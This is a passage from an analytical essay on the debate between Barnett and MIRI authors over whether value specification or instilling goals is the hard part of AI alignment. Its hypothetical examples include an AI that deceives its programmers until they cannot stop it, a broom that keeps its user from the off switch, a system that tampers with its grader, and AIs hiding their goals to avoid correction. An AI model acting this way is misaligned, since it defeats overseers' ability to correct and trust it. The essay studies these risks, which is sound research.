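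MIRI's terminology elsewhere fits Barnett's reading better. In an agenda for machine learning, Taylor et al. (2016) distinguish value specification, which is about getting the objective function right, from error tolerance, which they describe as designing systems that avoid large side effects even when the objective function is imperfectly aligned. They admit that the line can be blurry. The term "objective function" is also as ambiguous as "utility function" was.

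### A function that finds out what people value

Arbital defines value identification, in a passage Barnett quotes, as the problem of "pinpointing valuable outcomes to an advanced agent" and distinguishing them from other outcomes. The words "to an advanced agent" fit both readings, because pinpointing an outcome to an agent could mean giving it a correct description of the outcome or making the outcome its goal.

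Arbital's discussion of complexity is harder for MIRI to explain away. It says that building a nice AI might not be especially hard if the right thing were so simple to encode that a machine pursuing it was scarcely more complex than one that makes diamonds. Under the complexity thesis this is not the case, because "niceness requires a lot of work to specify". Here the difficulty of building a nice AI seems to follow from the difficulty of specifying niceness. A defender could say that "specify" means getting the information into the machine's goals, as it did in *Value is Fragile*. But the contrast with diamonds is awkward on any reading, because Soares had said that nobody knew how to make a machine reliably pursue diamond either.

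The entry on what Arbital calls the problem of fully updated deference contains the passage that people argue about most closely. Its author, whom Barnett takes to be Yudkowsky, says that ideally we would want a function that takes a complete, purely physical description of the universe and returns our true intended notion of value, $V$. If $w$ is the physical description, the function is

$$f(w)=V$$

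The output of $f$ is the whole standard for scoring outcomes, not a score for $w$. The universe contains human brains, and $f$ is a rule for finding in them what humans value. For the household robot, $w$ includes every atom of its owner, and $f$ returns her complete rule for scoring tidyings, including the parts about the jigsaw and the chipped mug.

No machine will ever have a complete description of the universe, so the entry also describes a *meta-utility function*, written $\Delta U$, which arrives at $V$ after updating on all the available evidence. Its author thinks $\Delta U$ could be much simpler than $V$:

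$$K(\Delta U)\ll K(V)$$

This is possible because most of the information comes from the evidence, just as "ask her" could replace the table of tidyings. But according to the entry, as of 2017 nobody had made a formal proposal for such a function that others hadn't immediately rejected.

After introducing $f$, Yudkowsky remarks that "this probably solves the whole problem", since superintelligences would be very good at guessing the state of the universe. If "the whole problem" means alignment, then in 2017 he thought alignment required only specifying values, and the later claim that the argument was about motivation is false. If it means only value identification, the remark has no bearing on how hard the rest of alignment is.

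The narrower meaning fits the wording better. The previous sentence is about "the central problem of value identification", and the reason given is that a superintelligence could supply the input that $f$ needs. That is a reason to expect the machine to find $V$ but not to pursue it, a distinction familiar to anyone who had written about paperclip maximisers. However, $\Delta U$ is a meta-*utility* function, which suggests that the author imagined it serving as an idealised agent's goal. In that case the agent pursues whatever $\Delta U$ settles on, and the entry assumes that the goal can be instilled without calling this easy.

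The problem that gives the entry its name arises even then. Suppose the robot is unsure what its owner values. When she reaches for the off switch, it lets her, because her reaching is evidence about her values. The more the robot has already learned, the less it learns from this evidence. Once it has updated on everything it can observe, it has no reason left to defer to her. If $\Delta U$ contained a mistake, the robot will be confident of the wrong $V$ and won't let her correct it.

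In the thread, Barnett interpreted the passage about $V$ in two ways. Either Yudkowsky wanted a function far better than human judgement, which Barnett thinks nobody needs to survive, or he thought in 2017 that the problem GPT-4 nearly solves was still unsolved. A commenter who defended MIRI replied that Yudkowsky does want something close to ideal alignment in the long run, but advises people to aim first for something easier, such as corrigibility.

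Barnett can fairly say that the entry treats value identification as a serious unsolved problem, but it is less clear that GPT-4 is the missing function. GPT-4 takes a description in words, so someone or something has to describe the physical state of the world without leaving out what matters. That step fails in Soares's diamond example.

### One cauldron

Yudkowsky (2016) considered a much smaller task in *The AI Alignment Problem*, a talk at Stanford on 5 May. He asked whether you could get an arbitrarily powerful agent to move one strawberry safely onto a plate if you could formally specify its preferences. He assumed that you can set the agent's preferences, so the remaining problem is deciding what to specify.

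MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an abridged transcript of the talk, has the example that became famous, the enchanted broom from *Fantasia*. Soares used it again in a talk at Google, which Barnett dates to 2017 and which survives as MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. The broom's utility function is

$$U=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the cauldron is full}\\ 0 & \text{if it is empty}\end{cases}$$

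Suppose that after a few buckets the broom estimates a 0.99 chance that the cauldron is full. It isn't certain because there might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. More water would raise the chance to 0.9999 and the broom's expected score by 0.0099. Nothing in $U$ counts against pouring, so the broom pours more.

Mickey's own utility function has many more terms. Soares gives him −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny and −1,000,000 if somebody dies. If the extra water is certain to flood the workshop, the plan that the broom scores at 0.9999 is worth about −9 to Mickey. The broom's function also has no term for stopping when he tells it to. If there is a 10% chance that he will switch the broom off before it finishes, its expected score falls to about 0.9, and it can recover the difference by keeping him away from the switch.

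Adding the missing terms helps up to a point. With the flood penalty in place, the broom will accept at most about one extra chance in 1,000 of a flood to gain the 0.0099. But it will still look for another way to gain it, perhaps by building more brooms to guard the cauldron. Both speakers treat this as a separate difficulty. Even with a goal that looks modest because the score can't exceed 1, the machine never reaches a point where it has tried hard enough. Soares says this is why small errors in the objective function have large effects.

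Yudkowsky goes through some attempts to make the broom try less hard. One subtracts a penalty for each part of the world the broom disturbs. This works until the broom learns that, because of gravity, moving anything disturbs everything, so every action carries the same penalty. Another penalises the broom for how far things end up from where they would have been if it had done nothing. A machine with that penalty might cure a patient's cancer and then make sure the patient died anyway, to keep the death statistics where they would have been. "We can't figure out how to say 'low impact,'" he tells the audience.

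An off switch turns out to be just as awkward. One can give the broom a second utility function that rewards it for suspending itself, and put that one in force when Mickey presses a button. If suspending is easier than filling the cauldron, the broom will then try to get him to press it. To remove the incentive, Yudkowsky and Soares add a correction to the second function:

$$\theta=\max_a E[U_{\text{normal}}\mid a]-\max_a E[U_{\text{suspend}}\mid a]$$

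If the broom can expect at most 0.9999 from filling and 1 from suspending, $\theta$ is −0.0001, which makes the broom indifferent between the two. But it now behaves as if nobody will ever press the button. It won't tamper with the button, but it will accept an update that deletes the button as dead code, or build helpers that ignore it.

#### What the cauldron was meant to show

Barnett reads the cauldron story as being about a machine that follows an instruction literally instead of doing what its user intended. Soares called the film a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and said in the same talk that the serious question is how to make sure "the objectives we've specified are correct". Barnett infers that MIRI expected objectives to be hard to specify.

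In the thread under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Bensinger replied that the broom has the wrong utility function, not the wrong beliefs, and that it understands the words "fill" and "cauldron". He said the puzzle is that small tasks are unnatural. It is hard to define an ordering of possible worlds that a machine could maximise by finishing the task without doing serious harm, and he saw no obvious patch, in training or elsewhere, that would make it easier to aim the machine at a limited task.

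This account of the talks is accurate, since they are mostly about how to write down a limited task. It also supports Barnett more than it seems to, because a wrong utility function is a failure of specification, and the broom pursues the one it has. Bensinger rules out the caricature in which MIRI's machines can't understand English, as Barnett already had. They differ on what was hard to specify. Barnett says it was the whole human value function, while the cauldron example is about the much smaller problem of how to ask for one full cauldron and nothing else.

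When asked about a flooded workshop, GPT-4 will answer that Mickey won't be pleased. This helps fill in the missing terms, but it doesn't show how to make a powerful maximiser stop at "full enough".

A commenter imagined how the argument would continue. The critic says that small tasks don't require a machine that maximises an ordering over possible worlds, since people already connect language models to robots that obey ordinary commands sensibly. If MIRI's theory implies that nobody can train a machine to do limited tasks, the critic adds, the theory is wrong. The defender answers that the trouble will start when machines make plans too complicated for people to supervise.

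The critic is right that MIRI said nobody knew how to direct a general AI to do mundane things safely. In a footnote to the Google talk, Soares wrote that he couldn't make an AI that put a strawberry on a plate without catastrophic side effects, no matter how large a computer he had. But he specified a *smarter-than-human* AI, so a language model that fills a cauldron sensibly doesn't contradict him. Listeners who remembered only the cauldron could still reasonably have expected weaker machines to struggle with it.

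#### The machine that wanted smiles

To explain why alignment is hard, Yudkowsky extended the story he had used against Hibbard, in which an AI pursues smiles and behaves well while it is weak. In the extended version, the AI becomes clever enough to think of injecting people with heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for administering drugs. The AI then thinks of altering people's brains to produce their own opiates, realises that the programmers would change its utility function if they knew, and behaves reassuringly until they can't stop it.

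Barnett takes this as evidence that Yudkowsky considered value identification one of the main reasons for the difficulty. The story does begin with a badly chosen function, and most of the lessons Yudkowsky draws from it are about functions whose highest-scoring outcome is one nobody considered. But the machine in the story knows that its makers would object, so it deceives them. Yudkowsky also warned the audience that he didn't mean the story as the most likely outcome. In October, Yudkowsky (2016) asked in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* what could be hard about "pointing" an agent at intended values or simple tasks. "Pointing" covers both choosing the target and making the machine aim at it.

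### Soares's two arrows

Soares separated these two problems in the Google talk more clearly than anyone at MIRI had before. He calls what the humans intend $V$ and the goal the machine ends up with $U$. The machine searches for actions that score highly on $U$, a process he calls "sorta-argmax" because there isn't time to check every action. He says the critical work is mostly in designing a good process for learning values and in making sure the search is "correctly hooked up" to the resulting $U$, and he draws a separate arrow for each.

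Barnett reads the arrows as showing that MIRI worried about specifying an objective and, separately, about getting an AI to maximise it. This is probably his best single piece of evidence, because one author names both problems in one sentence and calls both critical. But the problems are not quite as separate as he suggests, because if $U$ is the goal the machine *ends up with*, the arrow for learning values already includes some of what it takes to instil them.

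Soares also gives some indication of which problem he thought was worse. In MIRI's transcript, he says that the search contains "the most neglected, tractable, and important safety problems". He thought the most important part of alignment was being able to look inside the machine and confirm that it was pursuing the targets its makers had selected for. He said this years before GPT-4, and it supports the claim that MIRI's authors saw aiming the machine as the larger difficulty, though it doesn't imply that the other difficulty is small.

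He also considered the objection that a machine that understands language could take instructions in English. He answered that a machine may learn a great deal about human concepts without that knowledge changing its objective function. A false belief tends to lower the machine's score, so it has a reason to correct the belief, but it has no such reason to correct a wrong goal. Engineers would therefore have to define a process that improves the objective function itself as new information comes in. He thought it hopeless to write down everything people value, but "plausible" that somebody could specify a system that learned the concept of what people value, much as engineers had done with the concept of a cat. GPT-4's grasp of what people value is therefore roughly what he thought possible.

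Two of Soares's examples are more revealing than the arrows, because each removes one of the problems and leaves the other. In the first, he has a box that takes a description of any mathematical function and returns an input that makes the function's output extremely large. The box has no goals of its own, so there is no problem of making it care about the right things. Soares says he still wouldn't know how to use it to develop a new technology without causing a catastrophe.

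The second example is evolution. Natural selection optimised brains strictly for one very simple criterion, genetic fitness, so there was nothing complex to specify. Yet the resulting brains care about love, justice, good food and much else that used to go along with fitness, and humans invented birth control. Soares expects that a machine trained as a black box would likewise end up caring about things other than its training criterion. Two years later, Hubinger and colleagues called this problem inner alignment.

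Soares used the box to illustrate the difficulty of specification and evolution to illustrate the difficulty of motivation, which implies that he thought both were hard. The box can also be used to test Barnett's proposal. If Soares typed in "the rating that a language model gives to this description of the future", the box would return whichever description the model rated highest. That might be a wonderful future, or it might be a string of text that exploits a flaw in the model.

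## What the authors have said since 2023

Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger answered Barnett in October 2023, in the thread under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. All three said they had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble knowing human values. Soares and Bensinger called specifying those values a real part of alignment, though a much smaller part than instilling them in an AI. But Yudkowsky wrote as if the old texts had only been about what ends up in an AI's preferences.

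### Yudkowsky on prediction and preference

Yudkowsky replied that he had not thought at any time since 1996 that a superintelligence would find it hard to predict something as simple as whether a human will give a thumbs-up. He said that, in theory, giving a machine accurate beliefs is straightforward but shaping its preferences is hard, and that he has this distinction in mind whenever he talks about alignment. He told anyone whose close reading suggests that he thought otherwise in 2008 or 2018 to "back up and start over". The reply was the only comment from its account. One reader asked him whether he was using the right account, and another thought one of his tweets made it almost certain that the comment was his.

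He thought Barnett had missed a step in the argument. He says he meant that the thing people need to get into the AI's *preferences* is complex, not that an AI will have trouble working out what people want because their wishes are complex. He argues that nobody has a reliable way to put anything into an AI's preferences, and that trying is harder and more dangerous with a whole human morality than with a single bit.

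Yudkowsky grants that better prediction helps, because information has to get into an AI before it can get into the AI's preferences. But he compares it to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual-motion machine. An inventor can steadily improve the bearings, and the finished machine might use them, but this shouldn't make anybody more hopeful about perpetual motion. The comparison is stronger than his argument supports. Physics rules out perpetual motion, but Yudkowsky wrote in 2011 that Friendly AI was solvable. If he was right, progress on an easy part helps, even if only a little.

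His comment also doesn't discuss Barnett's main interest, a function outside the AI's motivation that people can query. The commenter who reduced Barnett's view to a piece of code that calls GPT guessed that Yudkowsky doesn't distinguish this function from what the AI merely knows because he thinks neither is the really hard part. On this guess, even if people had the function, the AI might not care about it, and the function would still contain a lot of bits.

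Other readers questioned the distinction between predicting human preferences and having them. One asked how anybody could know that GPT-4 only predicts them, given how little people know about its inner workings. Another pointed out that children seem to acquire morals partly by learning to predict how others will react and letting those predictions guide their behaviour. If machines can do something similar, prediction and preference are less separate in practice than in theory. Yudkowsky's distinction still holds for an idealised agent, whose beliefs and utility function are separate by definition, but a trained network may not be organised that way.

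In a second reply, to Gallabytes, Yudkowsky said how language models had changed his mind. He thought it was very bad news that AI had come from deep learning, because nobody can see how such systems work. He thought it was slightly good news that language models might end up at the centre of these systems, because some clever method might then make sentences in human language an essential part of an AI's thinking. He saw little hope in models that answer moral questions sensibly, and wrote that no sane plan would put a model's predictions of how people talk about morality in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather make an AI value things like corrigibility or low impact, which he said are missing from the training data because humans don't have those values. Somebody replied that people do talk about these ideas, so the training data must include them. That seems right about the concepts,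 though talk about them doesn't supply examples of anyone living by them.

### The preface of May 2024

Seven months later Yudkowsky added his preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He complains that people are presenting the essay as proof that he and MIRI expected superintelligences to have great difficulty understanding or predicting human values. He points out that the central example isn't literally about an AI, and says he would have used an AI if he had wanted to write about what AIs can't do. He says the essay's point is that human values are algorithmically complex. That point is part of a larger argument, where it matters for what people would need to get a superintelligence to want.

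The preface convincingly corrects the common misreading, but it doesn't answer Barnett, who had rejected the same misreading himself. Someone who thinks the essay is about the difficulty of *stating* a wish can accept every sentence of the preface. Yudkowsky now says that the story illustrates how much has to go into an AI's preferences. It does, but the Outcome Pump in the story obeys its settings, so all the difficulty is still in stating the goal.

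A reviewer of Barnett's post, whose remarks appear in a later copy of *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, accused Yudkowsky of "implausibly denying" that the essay is a parable about AI. That isn't quite fair, because the preface denies only that the example is literally about an AI, and then explains how it bears on superintelligence. A related comment there raises a better objection. The commenter argues that someone who read Yudkowsky's early essays in 2024 knows what they contain better than someone who read them in 2008 and relies on memory, and that this applies to Yudkowsky too. The commenter also disliked being told that an essay full of vivid disasters makes a single point about algorithmic complexity.

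### Soares on what is safe to optimise

Soares wrote the most detailed replies about specification. He began by defending his record, saying that he hadn't chosen the name "value learning" and may have applied it to a different problem from the one Bostrom had in mind. To show that he wasn't speaking from hindsight, he quoted the later abstract of his paper, which warns that a machine may understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

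He also recalled a conversation with people from OpenAI, or possibly Anthropic, in late 2021 or early 2022. They suggested testing whether language models had trouble with ethical questions, and he predicted that these would be no harder for the models than other questions. If he remembers correctly, he made this prediction at least a year before GPT-4 came out. However, nobody has produced a record of it, and he made it after GPT-3 had shown what language models could do. It also doesn't show what he thought when he wrote the paper.

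Soares then tried several times to work out why Barnett thought GPT-4's moral competence mattered. Soares said one attempt amounted to the claim that he had once expected AIs to have trouble understanding values. In the next, he suggested Barnett might mean that values had turned out to be easy to extract from human data, which would make them more like "diamond", a target with a compact description, and less like random noise. Choosing something worth optimising would then be easier than Soares had thought. Barnett said this attempt was the closest to his argument.

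Soares objects that good answers to ordinary moral questions don't specify what is safe to optimise. If Alice is in labour and your car has a flat tyre, for example, calling an ambulance is an excellent answer, but it gives a superintelligence little guidance about what to do with the galaxy. He expects serious trouble if engineers find the part of GPT-4 that represents "generally moral" and tell a powerful AI to push the world in that direction, even if the AI obeys.

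He remembered Yudkowsky describing the difference with a test. An AI that is unsure whether its objective is what humans value or what they give a thumbs-up to can find out by making something that looks good to people but isn't, and seeing how they rate it. The household robot might make a flat look immaculate in the photographs its owner checks, with the jigsaw and the chipped mug in the bin. If she approves, she has approved of something she doesn't value, and a robot that learned from her approval now has the wrong goal.

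Soares argued that people's values show up partly in how they reflect, resolve inner conflicts and respond to new ideas about what the world is made of, and that a list of their verdicts doesn't contain all of this. He therefore distinguished between a mind that continues to reflect and a concept extracted from one. A person whose mind ran on a computer might, with luck, build a wonderful future, but a powerful optimiser aimed at a concept that neuroscientists had extracted from that person's brain almost certainly wouldn't, unless they had picked exactly the right concept.

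#### Barnett asks for a prediction

Barnett thought this underrated GPT-4, which seemed to him to grasp many subtleties of human morality. He asked Soares to name something that people could do but models wouldn't be able to do by, say, 2028. He argued that if ordinary people can identify what is worth optimising, GPT-4 nearly can too. Soares answered that people can't, at least not directly or in a form that anyone could connect to a superintelligent optimiser. When Barnett allowed for indirect methods, such as group deliberation, Soares agreed that sufficiently careful humans could do it.

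Soares eventually predicted that if engineers trained an upcoming model only on data from before 1991 and asked it what superintelligent machines should do, it wouldn't invent anything like coherent extrapolated volition or indirect normativity. He admitted that this tests the relevant ability only tangentially. It's an odd reply to Barnett, whose standard was ordinary human judgement, because hardly any human had invented these things by 1990 either. A model could fail the test and still judge outcomes as well as most people do.

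The two men disagree less about optimisation than they seem to in this exchange. Elsewhere in the thread, Barnett wrote that a human-level specification might produce "weird bugs" when optimised to the extreme so, he said, people would still have to solve scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AIs whose work is too complicated for humans to check. He hoped that millions of AIs of roughly human ability, already aligned with human values, would help. Barnett therefore accepts that a function as good as human judgement may not be safe for a superintelligence to maximise, but he thinks it is good enough to build the systems that come first.

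#### Under a fifth of the problem

Soares also recalled having guessed that being able to aim an AI at something of one's choosing, such as diamond, is at least 80% of the problem. The rest is choosing what to aim at, and he thinks indirection is probably the right answer to most of that. The AI's goal would refer to what people would want, much as "ask her" stood in for the owner's table of tidyings. The remaining difficulty would be getting the reference right. For instance, a goal that refers to GPT's *model* of a human would reproduce any subtle flaw in how that model represents people doing philosophy.

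In the short term, he recommends aiming an AI at a "minimal pivotal act" before attempting any of this. People at MIRI use that term for the smallest task that would end the immediate danger from AI. Another reply on MIRI's side made the same point in terms of information, arguing that making a superintelligence corrigible takes fewer bits than making it behave like a trustworthy human, which takes far fewer than giving it humanity's extrapolated volition. The writer thought that even corrigibility would take a large number of bits, and that training an AI to be highly competent works against making it corrigible.

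Given this advice, the complexity of human values matters less to the present case for pessimism than readers of the early essays would expect. If the immediate aim is an AI that completes one task and lets people switch it off, nobody needs to put all of human morality into it. Alignment may still be extremely hard, but mostly because nobody knows how to give an AI any chosen goal, even one as simple as making diamond.

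### What training punishes

Someone in the thread asked why, if an AI can find human values when we ask it to, making it adopt them should be so much harder. Bensinger answered that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs but not when it has the wrong preferences. This is the main argument connecting the complexity of human values to the difficulty of making an AI care about them.

An AI that reasons badly about human psychology will probably reason badly about biochemistry and economics too, and its predictions will fail. Training it to predict well in one area therefore tends to improve its beliefs in others. But an AI that cares less about human welfare can predict the economy just as well. Bensinger concluded that people have to specify preferences directly, because an AI won't acquire them by doing well on simple measures of performance.

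He used economics to show where complexity comes in. To give an AI an excellent picture of the world economy, you'd give it good habits of reasoning and some basic knowledge, which are fairly simple, and let it discover the complicated part instead of typing in every fact. This wouldn't work if you wanted the AI to *value* one particular complicated state of the economy, because good reasoning doesn't lead to any particular final goal. The more complex the goal, the more you have to put in yourself. He therefore calls complexity a multiplier on the difficulty of instilling preferences, not the source of it.

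A toy calculation shows how the multiplier could work. Suppose a goal contains $K$ bits, each gets into the AI correctly with probability $p$, and every one of them matters. Then

$$P(\text{whole goal correct})=p^{K}$$

With $p=0.999$, a one-bit goal is instilled correctly 999 times out of 1,000, while a 10,000-bit goal is instilled correctly about once in 22,000 attempts. The numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that nothing corrects mistakes. That assumption is plainly false for beliefs, and the dispute is about whether it's true for preferences.

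#### The reply from 1a3orn

A LessWrong user called 1a3orn objected that the training loss, the score that training tries to reduce, determines which errors an AI is penalized for. If engineers devote half the training examples and half of every test set to doing the right thing, an AI with the wrong preferences will do badly just as an AI with false beliefs does. 1a3orn concluded that we should expect the AI to learn to act in ways we like. 1a3orn also drafted a reply for Bensinger, saying that this works for shallow systems but fails once AIs do things that people can't evaluate or that take them far from any training example.

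Bensinger agreed that training can push an AI *towards* a goal, but he named several ways in which the push is weaker for goals than for abilities. He imagined engineers who want an AI to maximise the amount of diamond in the universe:

- The AI might really want to calculate digits of pi, and believe that making diamonds is currently the best way to get there. It makes as many diamonds in training as an AI with the intended goal, so nothing in training selects against it.
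- Getting better at one Atari game tends to make an AI better at others, and abilities in general tend to come together. None of them brings a desire for diamonds with it.
- An AI with half the abilities it needs will tend to want the other half. An AI with half the intended goal, which perhaps likes carbon atoms a lot, is under no extra pressure to acquire the rest.

He added that trainers can't give a thumbs-down to destroying the world, because nobody would be left to give it.

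1a3orn was still unconvinced, especially by the claim about half a goal, and argued that as an AI learns, its remaining mistakes get smaller and the feedback on them gets more detailed. For example, an AI that has learned never to lie will get a bad score when it tells a Nazi where somebody is hiding, and so it learns the exception. 1a3orn also thought that MIRI's writers talk about goals and abilities as if some abstract force drew AIs towards them, whatever the training method, even though engineers control every adjustment that training makes.

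1a3orn seems to have the stronger argument about the half-finished goal wherever trainers can recognise the mistake. Feedback does correct the rule about lying, which is the sort of complicated detail that the toy formula treats as beyond correction. But this doesn't help with the AI that wants digits of pi, because that AI makes no mistakes for feedback to correct. A false belief can also survive training if it never affects a prediction, but the AI has its own reasons to fix the belief once it matters, as Soares had said at Google, whereas only other people have a reason to object to the goal.

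Another reader thought that those other people were part of reality too, and that the wrong preferences do carry a penalty because somebody might destroy or modify an AI whose goals were unwelcome enough. That's true, but the penalty applies only to goals that people notice and are strong enough to punish. An AI could avoid it by hiding its goals or by becoming too powerful to stop, which is what the pessimists were worried about.

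#### When everything gets easier to point at

One further argument in the thread bears directly on the claim Barnett later made, that an AI would need to care only about a function that is simple to point to. It came from a commenter who had no wish to discuss who had said what when. The commenter assumed that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits the data, and that simplicity depends on what the AI already knows. If $W$ is its model of the world, the odds between human values $h$ and some other goal $d$ that does equally well in training are then roughly

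$$\frac{P(h)}{P(d)}\approx 2^{\,K(d\mid W)-K(h\mid W)}$$

Suppose pointing to human values takes 120 bits and pointing to the other goal takes 110. The odds are then about 1,000 to 1 against human values. A better world model might reduce these figures to 20 and 10 bits. Both goals would be far easier to point to, but the odds would be the same. On this view, a low $K(h\mid W)$ is reassuring only if it's low compared with the alternatives.

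This is a good answer to anyone who thinks a short pointer is enough, but it assumes that training favours simple goals in this way, and nobody in the thread knew the real values of either term. The commenter suggested that prediction might be an unusually simple goal, in which case language models could end up with it as their only goal. But they wrote that it "could go either way" whether prediction is simpler than a goal that would lead an AI to deceive its trainers.

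### Who misread whom

Barnett replied to Yudkowsky in the thread that he had never accused anyone at MIRI of thinking it would be hard to get a superintelligence to understand humans. He suspected that Yudkowsky was responding to a composite of all the people who had put bad versions of the argument to him, and said he sympathised. In a later addendum, he complained that Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger had all rebutted a claim he hadn't made and that readers had upvoted their replies anyway. He said he was now pessimistic about having nuanced conversations on LessWrong.

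The complaint is accurate about their first replies. In his warning about close reading, Yudkowsky attacked a position that Barnett had disowned, and Soares and Bensinger both spent time denying that they had ever held it. The complaint is less fair to the rest. Soares apologised for making Barnett repeat himself and then addressed what he took to be the real argument. Bensinger said that he now better understood why Barnett distinguished a usable function from an AI that is merely good with language. He then denied Barnett's actual thesis, saying he didn't think MIRI had ever considered such a function an important part of the problem or expected that having one would solve much of it.

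Some readers blamed the post. One said Barnett's claim was close to the one he disowned, because he seemed to be saying that MIRI didn't expect an AI to both understand human values and tell us honestly about them. This reader hadn't found that claim in any of the texts Barnett cited. Barnett replied that the two claims were similar but distinct, and that for his purposes it was enough that MIRI had called value specification hard. Another reader admitted glazing over the paragraph that explains the distinction, because so much else in the post read as if Barnett had missed Yudkowsky's point. This reader thought the point still applied to an AI that answers ethical questions on request.

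Barnett then conceded that he had added that paragraph later. He said that the version the three men answered already contained another paragraph making essentially the same point, that GPT-4 openly shows people which outcomes are good. He seems to be right, but a second change to the post matters more. When he quoted his definition of value identification to Yudkowsky, it required a function that reflects human values "with high fidelity". The post now also requires that the function "can be optimized safely". That brings the definition closer to what Soares says he cared about, and makes it harder to argue that GPT-4 nearly meets it.

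John Wentworth, an alignment researcher who tried to explain MIRI's view to Barnett, thought the division was misleading. He described specifying values and aiming an AI at them as two parts of one problem. In his account, the AI has to contain a concept that matches the human one, in a form that its own search for plans can use, and the search has to aim at that concept. A function that answers questions from outside the AI would then do little to solve either part. Wentworth believed that the three authors would have accepted his summary as readily in 2016 as in 2023, but he was guessing about their past opinions.

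### How far the authors' word goes

Authors know things about their intentions that readers can't recover, and what these three say is consistent with what people around MIRI wrote before GPT-4, when nobody had a stake in the question. But they have a stake now, because if Barnett is right, they misjudged the difficulty of a problem they had worked on for years. They are also relying on memory, and Yudkowsky said he wished somebody had archived his old conversations so he could search them for proof. Even if he remembered perfectly, that would show only what he meant in 2007, and his readers were persuaded or misled by what he wrote.

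Someone who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares on MIRI's main accounts of the cauldron example said that it was never a forecast of what AI would be able to do. It was meant to be so annoyingly simple that a mathematician would go away and come back, in a week or a year, with a formal description of an agent that fills a cauldron and stops. The writer pointed out that Soares had filled his talk with qualifications about systems clever enough to foresee their own shutdown. Those qualifications are in the transcript, so readers can check them.

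Admissions also deserve more weight than denials, because they go against the speaker's interest. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't foreseen GPT-4, and so hadn't taken care to phrase his explanations in a way that would hold up after it appeared. Bensinger admitted that MIRI's use of "value specification" had probably been "needlessly confusing". He said MIRI had reluctantly adopted the term in 2014 for whatever part of alignment would be left if people could already make an AI reliably maximise diamonds, a part it considered "smallish but nontrivial". He also conceded that GPT-4 provides some evidence about how complex human values are, though not much, since it can learn many complicated things.

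Soares acknowledged that when he wanted to convince people that there was an outer alignment problem, he generally told them how fragile human values are, because that was the easiest first step for most audiences. The difficulty of describing goodness to a computer was therefore part of his public case, even if he privately thought it was less than a fifth of the problem. People who heard only the first step could easily have come away with Barnett's impression.

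Barnett told Yudkowsky that he might have misinterpreted some of Yudkowsky's remarks, and offered to correct any misinterpretation Yudkowsky could point to. A year later, Barnett thought it had been a mistake to answer MIRI in MIRI's own terms, but he hadn't changed his mind about the content of the post.

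## What the behaviour of language models can show

Experiments on language models can test some of the beliefs about AI that each reading attributes to MIRI's authors, though they can't reveal what Yudkowsky meant in 2007 when he wrote *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. If the authors thought it was hard to get a usable function that scores outcomes as people would, it matters whether a model's answers amount to such a function, and whether they stay sensible when another system is strongly optimised to score well on them. If the authors thought an AI could know what people want without acting on it, it matters how often models describe a rule correctly and then break it.

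### Verdicts as a reward

In the thread under *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett said he would use a model that can tell good outcomes from bad as a reward model, the part of a training system that scores an AI's behaviour. He thinks specifying values is basically what engineers need to do to build a good one. Another commenter wrote the plan out in steps. Engineers ask a future model whether an outcome is good or bad, and use its answers to train a second AI that acts in the world. The second AI attempts all sorts of tasks, and the model grades the results. If the household robot boxes up the jigsaw, it gets a bad grade. Barnett wouldn't commit to this exact sequence, because engineers would change a lot along the way, but he gave the general strategy an over 50% chance of working to his own satisfaction.

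The plan also needs a solution to inner alignment, which Barnett uses to mean training an AI to keep following its objectives in situations unlike its training, just as a child who learns that murder is wrong should still not want to murder anybody after growing up and gaining power over other people. The commenter thought this sounded like "basically the whole alignment problem", and asked what the second AI would want once somebody had solved inner alignment. It might want outcomes that the grader rates highly, which would give it a reason to tamper with the grader. It might instead want outcomes that the grader *would* rate highly if it were working normally, or simply what is good for people. Barnett chose the second option, though he said he might not have thought hard enough about the difference.

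The commenter then imagined that an AI with this goal reads a paper containing a harmful piece of text that the grader happens to score very highly. Nobody has tampered with the grader, so the AI produces the text, even if its training ended long ago. The engineers in this story have instilled exactly the goal they chose, but the grader is flawed, so this is a failure of specification.

A model that can be queried meets Barnett's test for a specification, since anyone can run it and check its answers. But it specifies only its own answers, which match what people value only as far as training has made them match. Several readers objected on these grounds. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought GPT-4 was predicting which preferences people would express if they had little time to think, because people in that position had supplied the feedback. He expected this to work well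 for now, but to fail when a much stronger optimiser relied on it.

Another reader doubted that models would soon judge outcomes as reliably as people do. This reader expected progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, because it is much easier to build a system that is usually right than one that reliably avoids mistakes. The reader admitted that this claim is hard to test fairly, because a proper test has to include attempts to trick the model, but people can be tricked too, and someone has to decide which tricks are unfair.

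### Why not telephone somebody?

Barnett had accepted the summary that all you need is a piece of code that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A commenter replied that the instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers is also very short. Nobody thinks telephones solved part of the alignment problem, and calling a moral philosopher or Paul Christiano instead wouldn't help. So anyone who finds GPT-4 encouraging needs to explain how to use it. Bensinger similarly asked what problem people solve by having an AI system put its questions to another AI, when it could already put them to a human.

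One answer is that a model can grade training attempts faster than a person can. Suppose training requires ten million graded attempts, and a person needs a minute for each. Working 2,000 hours a year, that person would take about 83 years, whereas engineers can run many copies of a model at once. Somebody on MIRI's side had suggested speed as a possible benefit, along with not having to hire thousands of people. Barnett said only that there was considerably more value in having the function in an actual computer. Elsewhere he said he was arguing that human-level moral reasoning had turned out easier to specify than MIRI's authors had suggested, not that it would help to solve alignment.

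In other replies, readers argued that a caller can't convey the whole background to a decision, and that the person on the telephone is slower and less intelligent than the AI. A language model built into the AI would be more like an adviser as clever as you are, plugged into your brain and using your own train of thought. One reader added that Yudkowsky himself sees some chance of a good result from making people more intelligent. If so, the problem with the telephone is the person's limited understanding rather than their values.

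The same reader thought the comparison showed a change in how people expect to build AI. In the older picture, engineers build a machine from parts that are good at abstract reasoning, and the machine learns what humans value only after it is finished. The engineers therefore have to describe human values in advance, before the machine has any concept of them to point to. In the newer picture, the parts already contain concepts of human values, and engineers can point to those directly. The reader admitted that this is hard for now because people understand so little of what happens inside the models.

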